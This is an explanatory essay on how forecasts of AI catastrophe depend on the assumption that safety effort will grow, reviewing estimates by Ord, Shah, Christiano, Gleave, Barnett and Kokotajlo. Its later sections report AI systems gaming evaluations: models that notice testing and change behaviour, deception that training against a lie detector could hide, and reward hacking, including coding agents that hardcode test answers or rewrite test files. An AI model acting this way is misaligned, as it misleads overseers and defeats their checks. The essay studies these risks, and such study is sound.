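# The assumption that alignment effort will grow with AI capability and danger

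## What the assumption says and where it enters a forecast

Forecasts of how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe depend partly on the technology and partly on what people do about it before the most dangerous systems exist. Many of the more optimistic forecasts rest on the rising-effort assumption, the premise that safety effort will grow substantially as AI becomes more capable and its dangers more visible. This is a claim about how researchers, companies, funders and governments will act, and a forecaster can combine it with almost any view of how dangerous AI itself is.

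### Alignment and safety effort

Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them, though usage varies. The research agenda *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a common definition that covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour, and a narrower working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Researchers use the narrower one because they still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have.

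The difference matters for catastrophic risk because a system could behave as intended in every test and differently when nobody is monitoring it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) borrows a model from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. Misalignment can arise because the principal specified the wrong objective. For example, a company that trains a customer-service system to close complaints quickly may get one that closes them without resolving anything. Misalignment can also arise because the agent has information that the principal lacks, and that gap presumably widens as systems become more capable than the people supervising them.

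Safety effort is the people, money, computing power and AI labour devoted to preventing catastrophic harm from AI. Alignment research is the part most relevant to the rising-effort assumption, but the field is wider. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an updated agenda, also covers assessing risks, monitoring systems after deployment, and preparing society for failures. The definition includes AI labour because leading developers already use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety evaluations. Using AI systems to do or speed up alignment research is called AI-assisted alignment.

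### What a forecast of AI catastrophe estimates

A forecast of this kind gives the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, and forecasters choose very different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked its panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if it is rapid.

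*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds and let them revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 was 21.5%, assuming no new safeguards. This is much higher than 1%, but the survey counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as catastrophic, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

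All such numbers are judgements. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, contrasts them with estimates for asteroids, where scientists can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, or a theory that could replace one. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, AI experts at the 75th percentile gave a 12% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, at least a hundred times what forecasting specialists at the 25th percentile gave. That gap is a good reason to distrust any single figure and to ask what went into it. A large part of any such figure is an assumption about how people will behave.

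Unlike an asteroid's path, the danger from AI can depend on how worried people are, because the same societies, and sometimes the same companies, build both the hazard and the defences against it. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute survey reasoned similarly in their written answers. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt, and some respondents expected warning events to bring protective rules before deaths could reach the 10% threshold.

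### The five links

The assumption is often stated in a sentence. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, summed up conversations with five relatively optimistic researchers by saying that their optimism often came from the belief that highly capable AI will arrive gradually and that people will fix problems as they find them. Spelled out, that sentence contains a chain of five claims:

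1. The danger becomes visible, through accidents, near misses or laboratory tests.
2. People with influence over research recognise what they are seeing as a serious danger.
3. Resources move toward the problem.
4. The resources produce working solutions.
5. Developers adopt those solutions in time.

Each link can fail while the others hold.

Whether problems become visible depends a good deal on gradual takeoff, in which AI capability rises through many intermediate levels, so that weaker systems can show problems before stronger ones exist. Even then the problems may stay hidden, because some models can now tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a finding by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 voiced awareness of being tested so often that the evaluations could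 not provide reliable evidence of its alignment.

Developers can also see a failure and misread it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in 2019, Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed a case where an AI system tries to deceive its developers and they blame unfamiliar input. He thought it would be strange if a system deliberately hid information and nobody investigated, but he admitted he had no particular argument that this couldn't happen. If it did, the evidence would exist, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to spend more on alignment.

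Even if people recognize a problem, they may not put resources into solving it. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers in Bergal's interviews, described a feeling among AI researchers that work on safety is premature because "100s of times more people" will naturally take it up nearer the time. The opposing view, which Bergal attributes to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a group long pessimistic about alignment), is that people will have incentives to hack around a problem and redeploy the system. On that view, people do put in resources, but they use them for patches rather than a solution.

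Adding researchers may also not produce an answer in the time left. Some of the work may be serial, with steps that must be done in order, so more people would not shorten it in proportion. If a method needs five successive experiments of six months each, a thousand people who start a year before the deadline will miss it by eighteen months, unless they find a way around some of the experiments.

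Adoption is the link that has most clearly failed. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. For AI-generated sexual abuse material, for example, it describes the science as comparatively mature and attributes much of the remaining problem to standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can easily remove. A company might act faster against a threat to its own survival than against these present-day harms, but in these cases the harm occurred even though the research had already been done.

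### Three kinds of estimate

A forecaster has to decide how much of this chain to include before giving a number. There are three common choices, illustrated here with invented figures:

- A business-as-usual estimate holds concern and resources at today's level. "If safety teams and budgets stay as they are, the chance of catastrophe this century is 40%."
- A no-extra-intervention estimate assumes that one named group does nothing more, while everyone else may still respond. "If charitable funders add nothing further, the chance is 20%."
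- An all-things-considered estimate is the forecaster's actual best guess, with the expected response of society already counted. "Given everything I expect people to do, the chance is 16%."

One person could hold all three of these views without contradiction. The 20% figure sounds like a forecast for a world that ignores the problem, but it may include a large response from companies, universities and governments. Published forecasts differ in which kind they give, and people who quote them often leave out the label. A commenter under Bergal's *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* noticed that Shah's 90% chance of things going well had been stated with three different conditions: no additional intervention "by us doing safety research or something like that", no additional intervention at all, and no additional intervention from "current longtermists" (people who give great weight to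 the long-run future). Shah said the last version was the best and that at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%.

The business-as-usual estimate is also hard to define for AI. A reader of AI Snake Oil, later renamed AI as Normal Technology, pointed out that climate forecasters have a fairly clean baseline without mitigation, because cutting emissions is a separate activity from running a factory. AI has no such baseline, because a system that does what its user wants is also a better product, so companies work on controllability for ordinary commercial reasons. The reader concluded that the whole probabilistic approach was useless, which seems too strong. The objection rules out an estimate that assumes no effort at all, but it is much weaker against one that holds effort at today's level, including commercial work. Forecasters still need to state whether they assume that commercial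 work will grow along with the products.

### How the assumption moves the number

Let q be the chance that safety effort rises enough, r1 the risk of catastrophe if it does, and r0 the risk if effort stays at today's level. The all-things-considered risk R is then

R = q·r1 + (1 − q)·r0

This is an ordinary weighted average over two possible futures. Here r0 is the business-as-usual estimate, and the rising-effort assumption enters through q.

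Two forecasters who agree on every technical question can still reach different risk estimates if they disagree about q, how likely society is to increase its effort enough. If both think the risk is 40% when effort stays where it is and 10% when it rises enough, a forecaster who sets q at 80% gets R = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. One who sets q at 20% gets 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%, more than double the first estimate.

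Rearranging the identity as R = r0 − q·(r0 − r1) shows that the effect of q on R depends on the gap between r0 and r1. In the invented case the gap is 30 percentage points, so every 10-point rise in q lowers R by 3 points. Somebody who thinks alignment is easy might put r0 at 4% and r1 at 2%, and moving q from 20% to 80% would then lower R only from 3.6% to 2.4%. Somebody who thinks it is close to impossible might put r0 at 95% and r1 at 90%, and the same move would lower R from 94% to 91%. The rising-effort assumption therefore makes the most difference to the forecasts of people who think the problem is serious but soluble.

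Readers cannot tell from a published R alone which beliefs produced it. The first forecaster's 16% would also come from r0 = 18%, r1 = 8% and q = 20%, which are the estimates of someone fairly unworried about the technology but pessimistic about society.

Surveys sometimes supply parts of the identity. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about two scenarios. In one, organisations and governments continue existing practices without additional AI-specific safeguards. In the other, they make what MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a plain-language companion to the study, calls "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts". The number of risks with more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 fell from 18 of 24 in the first scenario to five in the second, though all 24 stayed above 5%. These pairs resemble r0 and r1, although those efforts go well beyond alignment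 research. Turning them into a best guess about the future would still require a value for q.

Three of the five links determine q, the probability that effort rises: visibility, recognition and the movement of resources. If each has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, q is about 51%. The other two links, whether the research works and whether developers adopt it, affect r1. Suppose the risk falls to 2% if both hold and stays at the original 40% if either fails. An r1 of 10% then requires about a 79% chance that both hold. A forecaster who gives a high q and a low r1 has therefore taken a favourable view of all five links, perhaps without considering each one.

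The quantities are also not independent. Rapid progress in AI could raise q by making the danger hard to ignore, and raise r1 by leaving less time for the research.

### Rising, rising enough, and keeping pace

The two-case identity leaves out the possibility that effort rises but not enough, which can be added as a third case. Suppose there is a 50% chance that effort rises enough (risk 10%), a 30% chance that it rises partway (risk 25%) and a 20% chance that it stays flat (risk 40%). R is then 20.5%. Treating the partial rise as no rise would give 25%, and treating it as sufficient would give 16%. Evidence that safety budgets are growing counts against the flat case, but it does not by itself show whether effort is rising enough.

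Whether safety effort grows "enough" also depends on what it is measured against. Suppose the number of safety researchers goes from 100 to 400 while the number of people making AI more capable goes from 10,000 to 80,000. Safety effort has quadrupled in total but halved relative to capability work, from one researcher per hundred to one per two hundred. The actual trend appears to go in the same direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for faster investment in safety research because capability investment "continue[s] to outpace safety efforts".

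Which measure matters depends on whether safety methods carry over to later systems. If a method works on every later system, the total work done before the dangerous systems arrive matters, and a shrinking share is tolerable. If each generation of systems brings new failures that need fresh study, safety work has to keep pace with capability work. The phrase "today's level" in a business-as-usual estimate is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean today's headcount or today's share. In the example above, a forecaster who holds the share constant has already assumed an eightfold rise in safety researchers, and so has built much of the rising-effort assumption into r0.

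## Forecasts that count on growing safety effort

*The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, contains one of the clearest examples of a forecast that already includes society's response. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at 1 in 10. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or anything else that permanently destroys humanity's potential.

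Both numbers are all-things-considered estimates. Ord explained that they allow for people coming to take the risks very seriously, and that a business-as-usual estimate would have been substantially higher. He left out the higher number because he thought it would overstate the chance of catastrophe. He compared the situation to humanity heading towards a game of Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He expected people to remove one before pulling the trigger, and thought there might just be time to remove the second. The comparison covers all the risks together, so we can't tell from it how much the AI estimate depends on the expected response.

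Ord's reason for expecting more effort was very general: as risks escalate, people notice and respond. He also said his risk estimates would come down if humanity did better than he expected.

### Ord's number four years later

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed four of the largest risks but gave no new probabilities. He said he had rounded his original estimates, usually to the nearest factor of 10, and none had changed by that much. He called the picture for AI mixed. He saw both good and bad effects in the shift from game-playing agents to language models, and he considered the race between companies bad and the growth of government interest good. When the interviewer in the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* asked whether AI was still the most speculative major risk in the book, Ord replied that the case was "certainly less speculative now",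 which describes the strength of the argument and does not change his estimate of 1 in 10.

Ord's unchanged estimate is weak evidence that the expected response occurred. He rounds so coarsely that he could have become much more or less hopeful about society and still have said 1 in 10. The talk is more useful for its account of how people responded to the other three risks.

Climate change fits the pattern Ord was counting on. Emissions are heading between the lower two of the four standard pathways, well below the worst one, and Ord credits human action with bringing them below business as usual. Scientists have also narrowed their estimate of how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide, but he treats this separately because they didn't reduce the risk, only discovered that the extreme cases had been less likely all along. The same distinction applies to AI, since a forecaster's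 estimate of the risk can fall because people worked on alignment or because alignment turned out to be easier than it looked.

Funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction fell as nuclear danger rose. Russia's invasion of Ukraine increased the danger, and around the same time the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of this funding, left the field. Experts had to look for other careers when they were needed more than they had been in three decades.

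Covid was the most direct test of Ord's claim in the book that a clear and present danger would move people to action. It did for a few months, and then the response polarised along existing national and political lines. Many biosecurity specialists had planned for a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments overspend on protection after a crisis and then forget about it. According to Ord, the panic stage never came. Spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointing in the UK and worse in the US.

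Only one of the three comparisons clearly supports the premise behind Ord's 1 in 10 estimate. AI itself had more attention from governments by 2024 than Ord could have counted on in 2020, but the laboratories had come to depend on large corporate partners for computing power, and those partners wanted products quickly.

### Shah's 90%

The interviews Bergal summarised date from 2019, when much of the evidence about dangerous AI was still theoretical. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave the most explicit number, a roughly 90% chance that things go well. AI Impacts describes this estimate as extremely rough and says it was Shah's view before taking other researchers' opinions into account.

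The other 10% covers only human extinction caused by AI systems "adversarially optimizing against humans", a wording that Shah later endorsed. It leaves out a future in which people slowly hand the economy over to AI systems and end up with no real say in it. Shah raised that possibility in the interview and thought it might amount to losing control of the future without any deception.

The estimate assumes no further work by longtermists, but it relies heavily on extra effort by everyone else. Shah imagined that the AI safety field vanished while its past results remained and conscientious AI researchers stayed in their jobs. He thought the outcome would still be fine because "people will notice failures and correct them".

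Shah's main reason for expecting that effort was gradual takeoff, which would let developers learn from smaller failures first. According to AI Impacts, he cited fairness as a precedent, because a large research field grew up after someone noticed that AI systems were treating people unfairly. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example is decent evidence that researchers move towards a visible problem, but weaker evidence about a danger serious enough that developers would have to stop deploying until they had a solution.

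Shah also appealed to developers' self-interest, arguing that extinction is as bad for the company that causes it as for everyone else. A state benefits from being able to threaten its rival with nuclear destruction, but a developer gets no such benefit from losing control of an AI system. In a newsletter about the interviews, Shah put this in terms of game theory. Racing slightly faster gives a party a little more power over the future but also adds a little extinction risk, so each party does best by being careful. He would worry more if the risk were real but not everyone agreed that it was by the time powerful systems existed, or if a small lead in a race could bring a decisive advantage.

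Shah's two further reasons had little to do with effort. He expected more capable systems to be easier to understand, because they would learn concepts that people also use, such as objects, causes and deception. If he was right, a given amount of safety work would achieve more. He also doubted that future systems would divide neatly into a goal and a general intelligence serving it. The classic arguments for catastrophe tend to assume this division, so his doubt mostly made him less confident in those arguments.

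### How much rests on gradual progress

Shah gave a very different forecast for a sudden jump in AI capability. If the best AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70%. He said he endorsed this figure even less than his others because he didn't understand what such a world would look like.

A 70% risk in sudden-jump worlds is consistent with a 10% overall risk only if Shah thought the chance of a jump was at most one in seven. If he thought it was one in ten, sudden-jump worlds would contribute 7 of the 10 percentage points (0.1 × 70%), and the risk in gradual worlds would be about 3%. Shah's 70% and 10% are rough, off-the-cuff figures, so this arithmetic is weak evidence. But it suggests that most of his remaining worry may have been about worlds where nobody has time to respond.

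Society's response accounts for only part of the gap between 3% and 70%, though. Shah noted that a sudden jump would also undermine several of his other reasons, including the one about human-like concepts.

According to AI Impacts, he stressed that "gradual" didn't necessarily mean slow in calendar time. He meant that a system twice as capable as a human would come before one three times as capable, and so on. But people need calendar time to notice problems, hire and do research, so the intermediate steps would be of limited use to them if they were a week apart.

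Shah said case studies of how people have dealt with new technologies, or studies of how AI researchers think about problems, could change his mind about whether the field would handle failures by default. He found it harder to imagine evidence that would convince him of the worst case, in which an AI system turns on people even though no earlier system tried to deceive them.

### Christiano's 10%

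According to Shah's summary, Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that concerted effort by longtermists could bring this down to 5%. The 10% figure looks like the complement of Shah's own.

Christiano based his optimism on what the summary calls "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a last chance to escape harm. There might be no serious problem, or one that a little effort can handle, or people might coordinate to avoid building AI systems that destroy value. He gave each of these a decent probability, and any one of them is enough to avoid doom. Only some of them need effort to rise, so his optimism depended less on the assumption than Shah's did.

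Commenters under the newsletter objected that readers would confuse a loss of expected value with a probability. Part of Christiano's argument was that very few things can each remove 10% of the future's value, because otherwise almost none would be left. A hundred independent hazards of that size would leave about 0.003% of it. Most expected value therefore lies in robust worlds, which face few such hazards, but these worlds aren't necessarily more likely. One commenter compared this to falling from a 90-storey building, where most of the expected value lies in the cases where there happens to be a net, even though there probably isn't one.

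The two measures can differ widely. Suppose half of all possible worlds are robust, with a 10% chance of AI catastrophe, and half are fragile, with a 50% chance. Suppose the fragile worlds also face so many other hazards that they contain almost no expected value. AI then removes about 10% of total expected value, while the probability of an AI catastrophe is 30%. Somebody deciding where to donate might reasonably use the first number, but somebody asking whether AI is likely to kill them needs the second. Christiano's 10% and Ord's 1 in 10 are different quantities in the same way.

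Christiano thought the case for AI risk was not yet very compelling, so he wasn't surprised that few people cared, and he expected them to take better arguments more seriously. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought the case was already compelling. If they were right, the indifference of 2019 was a bad sign for future effort, because people had ignored a strong argument. The shortage of safety researchers was consistent with both forecasts.

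This disagreement should get easier to settle as the evidence of danger improves. If the evidence becomes strong by everybody's standards and the effort still doesn't come, Christiano's explanation can't account for this. He named observations that would shift his view. One was a non-catastrophic "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave and then takes it. Another, which Bergal records, was how well the relevant institutions solve similar problems.

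Christiano was also fairly relaxed about the lack of a solution so far. He thought researchers usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible, and that even a proof of impossibility would help by giving everyone a reason not to build the dangerous system. Shah agreed about clean problems but doubted that alignment was one, because nobody can state it without relying on loose ideas such as what a system is "trying" to do.

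### Gleave's crowd of future researchers

Adam Gleave expected "100s of times more people" to work on alignment, which is the clearest statement of the rising-effort assumption in the interviews. This expectation shaped how he thought about what to work on. He wanted to lay foundations that a much larger group could use later, rather than try to solve every problem immediately.

Gleave's main estimate was about a 10% chance that alignment is as hard as a caricature of MIRI's position would have it, with any design unsafe unless it rests on mathematical principles. If it is easier than that, he thought, the many ordinary machine-learning researchers who join late would have a reasonable chance of solving it, especially since they would have better tools. As an early sign of such researchers taking up alignment, he mentioned some who turned to imitation learning, in which a system copies human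 behaviour, after finding that they could not write down everything they wanted as a reward for the system to maximise. They were working on a small commercial version of an alignment problem because it had got in their way.

According to Bergal's notes, he said that AI research had "almost gotten obsessed with producing flashy results", and he doubted that it would focus on safe and reliable systems until it faced very strong external or commercial pressure. So he expected more researchers to work on safety, but later than he would have liked. He said he would worry more if he saw an arms race, or better evidence for speculative dangers such as a trained system developing goals of its own. He would worry less if AI researchers spontaneously did more work on the relevant problems.

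Of the optimists in the series, only the economist Robin Hanson argued for delaying most of the effort until the problem became clearer. Shah, Christiano and Gleave all thought safety work was already worth doing.

Bergal talked mostly to technical researchers, but she noticed that many of the reasons she heard were not particularly technical. One example was the claim that AI researchers will stop and correct a broken system instead of patching it and carrying on. She thought economists or sociologists might be better placed to judge such questions. Shah made a similar point when he reread his own forecast some months later. He wrote that most of his optimism came from expecting warning signs that the field wouldn't ignore, and from thinking that the arguments for risk were not watertight.

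This affects how much authority the forecasts have. An alignment researcher knows a great deal about why a training method might fail, but their view on whether a company will delay a product because of that failure is closer to an insider's informed guess.

### The surge of attention in 2023

In late 2023, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued that stories of AI catastrophe had long relied on an "inattentive humanity", a society that either misses the danger until too late or does little about it. One of his examples was a scenario published the year before by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in which somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets the event as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had objected that harm from a new technology that gets more powerful every year would frighten people far more than an oil spill, which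 is a familiar kind of accident and doesn't make them expect many more.

Barnett thought events had proved Schubert right, and cited President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the UK's AI safety summit, a hearing in Congress, an open letter calling for a pause in training larger models, heavy press coverage, and a statement in which leading AI scientists warned of extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy. Barnett also inferred from the timing that impressive language models had prompted the reaction more than any campaign by people already worried about AI. If so, the reaction fits the assumption. A few months later, Ord called much the same events an amazing shift for 16 months.

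From this Barnett derived a forecast with a date on it. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt AI safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He listed methods that would count, including:

- testing a model rigorously in a simulation
- altering its internal weights to make it "drunk" and then questioning it
- having a second model act as a lie detector
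- looking for hidden motives with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings

He did not claim that any of these would be foolproof.

His reasons were that people think ahead and often listen to experts, that capabilities would rise noticeably over years, and that people naturally care about not being killed. He expected rules to become stricter as systems became more capable. If deception proved very hard to detect, he expected evidence of that to build up and regulators to adjust. He accepted that alignment might be too hard for any normal level of regulation, though he saw no strong evidence that it was. He thought society might well neglect one problem, the long-term drift of AI systems' values.

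The most prominent item on his list, Biden's order, lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Britain kept the institute it had set up around the time of the summit but renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US renamed its own institute that June, dropping the word "safety".

The forecast could still come true by 2035, and it never depended on one order. But capability rose throughout those fifteen months while the main federal measure disappeared, which counts against the expectation that rules would tighten steadily as capability grew. Barnett was right that society would notice, but he had weaker evidence that this attention would lead to commitments that survive a change of government.

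His forecast could also come true without producing safety effort that lowers risk. A rule requiring companies to test for deception creates demand for people who can do it, and probably some funding, but it does not produce a test that works on a system that knows it is being tested.

### Shah six years on

Shah now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of work). In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 4 December 2025, Robert Wiblin introduced Shah's position as a minority one, since most people in AI safety expect AI to acquire disastrously wrong goals unless people work extremely hard to prevent it.

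Shah still disagreed. He considered catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify his career but had seen no compelling argument that it happens by default. He thought developers could easily train systems to deceive by accident, and that this was perhaps even likely. But developers train systems on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, so he thought the natural prediction was a system that cheats to get a good score within that time. Taking over the world would require much longer-term goals, though he didn't rule out that short-term cheating could generalise into them.

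Shah also still expected to see many of the problems in advance and do something about them. He acknowledged the weak point in this. At some moment AI systems go from being too weak to take over to being strong enough, and a system that recognises the moment could behave well until then. Safety methods have to keep working through that change, and nobody can test them on the change itself in advance. He thought developers could still make progress beforehand on the underlying difficulties, such as how to supervise work that people struggle to follow.

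He took almost no comfort from how well-behaved current models seem, because the problems that originally worried him concern systems smarter than their supervisors, and he did not think AI had reached that point. This standard is more demanding than the one many optimists use, so his confidence rested largely on work that had not yet been done.

Shah had changed his view of where the response would fall short. He expected that if AI speeds up capabilities research, it will speed up alignment research in much the same way, provided companies devote the computing power to it. He was less hopeful about governance, which needs different skills and involves institutions that may not want to use AI at all. He said it would be "so shocking if there weren't any" problems that required governments, though he could not name particular ones.

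Shah's account of working at a large developer also complicates the idea that people fix problems as they find them. A model such as Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly violate several others. Wiblin asked whether this would make it hard to respond quickly to a new danger, and Shah said it would, to some extent. His team could adjust filters around the model fairly easily, but changing the model itself was slow. He advised outsiders to treat AI companies as if they were apathetic because, although he said they do care, they can make only a few safety improvements at a time. His own team now needed people who could get obvious measures into the product more than people with new ideas.

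In 2019 Shah's forecast depended on whether researchers would take the problem seriously. By 2025 he was describing a company that had researchers who took it seriously and a backlog of known improvements it had not yet adopted. In terms of the five links, the difficulty had moved from recognition and resources to adoption.

Shah also didn't expect promises to close the gap. He thought companies could always get out of a public safety commitment, and gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example, since later versions had softened strong language in the first. He approved of the softening, because research keeps changing what the best action is. But it means that a forecaster who counts on companies doing more as the danger grows can't treat their published promises as a guarantee. Shah preferred to have outside experts with enough access to check what companies do.

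Shah's original 90% is now very hard to score because it was conditional on longtermists contributing nothing more after 2019, and they did contribute more. Shah and some of the others whose extra work he had set aside went on to run safety teams at the companies whose ordinary diligence he was relying on.

### A forecast that expects a weak response

Forecasters can also state the response they expect and find it inadequate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, did this in 2026 with *AI 2040*. In its scenario, called Plan A, the US and China agree to ban runaway AI progress and verify each other's compliance, so superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

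Kokotajlo and Rodriguez (2026) discussed the plan's likelihood separately, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and his co-authors on the plan put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it happens. Under current conditions, he thought AI systems were more likely than not to turn on people.

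These can stand in for q, r1 and r0, but only roughly, because the catastrophes are not defined identically. If "more likely than not" means 60%, then a 5% chance of Plan A lowers the overall risk from 60% to about 58%, and a 20% chance lowers it to 51%. Plan A would greatly reduce the risk if it happened, but it changes the forecast little because Kokotajlo doubts that it will.

He was not especially pessimistic about the technical problem. He thought a solution was plausible within a few years, given a decade and a large workforce of trustworthy AI researchers. But he doubted there would be enough time. He expected AI research to be fully automated by the end of 2028, and he thought developers would need to stop and redo work several times on the way to superintelligence, partly because a misaligned system could hide its failures. Shah, by contrast, expected years to pass between the first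 automated AI researchers and any full-blown explosion in capability, because the first ones would be expensive and inefficient.

Kokotajlo's 5–20% is also a judgement about politics, and one reader of the AI Futures Project announcement thought the plan assumed too much about politicians. To this reader, it seemed to assume that by 2028 political leaders would see AI as a race to superintelligence, with every decision tied to relations with China. The reader doubted that most politicians would connect AI with relations with China at all, and thought a government alarmed enough to act might take over the AI companies instead.

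## Whether warning signs lead researchers to real fixes

The optimists of 2019 predicted that when an AI system misbehaved, researchers like themselves would find out why and correct it. Enough systems have misbehaved since then to check the prediction.

The check depends on the difference between a patch and a fix. A patch stops only the failure that somebody saw, while a fix removes the cause, so the failure also doesn't return on new tasks, in more capable systems or when nobody is looking. Bergal thought this was a large part of what separated the optimists from MIRI. She suggested studying how people in technology correct software faults when doing so costs them short-term profit.

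### The case for expecting fixes

Shah expected that in a gradual takeoff, survivable failures would come first and developers would learn from them, because no developer wants a system that turns on it. In the AI Impacts interview, he said he could not really picture AI causing extinction without deception. If a system openly pursued a bad goal, people would notice and switch it off. They could also switch off a system that never thought about people, because it would have no plan for stopping them. A dangerous system would therefore have to deceive people, and Shah said he would be very surprised if nobody had seen an earlier, weaker system do the same.

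This assumes that systems start trying to deceive while they are still bad at it, much as children lie before they can lie well. If systems become skilled at deception before they try it, there may be no clumsy attempts for anyone to notice.

Research on deception has since grown, much as fairness research did in Shah's precedent after someone noticed the unfairness. But a field can produce papers for years without solving the problem it studies. Adam Gleave drew a more cautious comparison with self-driving cars, which he thought had a reasonably good safety record, but in a field where the risks are very obvious.

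### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event would ever make it clear to people that it was time to act. He began with an experiment from the 1960s in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke seeped into the room. About three quarters of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, but one in ten did when seated with two actors who ignored it.

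Yudkowsky argued that people who see smoke already know there may be a fire, and that an alarm adds common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no such alarm for artificial general intelligence. Leading researchers had said they would believe it was close when they could personally see how to build it with current tools, or when their own work stopped feeling difficult. Yudkowsky thought it would be too late by then.

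Part of this argument has not held up, because it became respectable for researchers to voice concern about AI without any single event serving as an alarm. In 2023, well before any catastrophe, leading AI scientists signed a public statement about the risk of extinction, and researchers who spoke up after that had respected colleagues on their side.

The narrower claim, that there is no agreed point at which caution becomes urgent, has held up better. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president Greg Brockman said people could eventually see it as the start of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). If so, they will have recognised that point only afterwards.

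Yudkowsky's argument was also mainly about whether people would see powerful AI coming. A developer who is unsure how close powerful AI is can still fix a system that cheats today.

### Patches, and failures that hide

The other objection is that researchers will notice the failures but may not fix them properly. A commenter under Shah's newsletter described a strong culture in machine learning of "apply random fixes until something looks like it works". MIRI argued, in Shah's summary, that alignment is so hard that trial and error will only produce solutions that appear to work. Shah replied that he expected the field to solve the problems properly, but that he didn't know why other people's intuitions differed from his.

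A patch can also make a problem harder to see. Suppose a developer uses a detector that catches four in five of a model's lies, and trains the model against the ones it catches. The model may learn to stop lying, or it may learn to tell only the lies the detector misses. Either way, the detector stops finding lies. In the second case, training would have removed the clumsiness that made Shah's early deceivers easy to spot.

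So a capable system might conceal a problem without any long-range plan, because ordinary training pressure could be enough. That makes such concealment a more immediate worry than an AI that waits years to act. Reward hacking is a good place to look for it because researchers have known about reward hacking for a decade, never doubted that it was real, and had commercial reasons to get rid of it.

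### Ten years of reward hacking

Reward hacking is scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained on a boat-racing video game, where players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published the same year, listed reward hacking among five practical problems for the field.

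One natural remedy was to replace the points with human judgement. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two video clips looked better. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges see depth, which solved the problem for that robot but was plainly a patch.

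After human judgement became a standard part of training language models, the cheating changed form. Vaid (2026) notes in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that models trained to produce what evaluators prefer tend to agree with users' views. Some coding agents cheat by writing code that recognises a test and outputs the expected answer, and others rewrite the test files.

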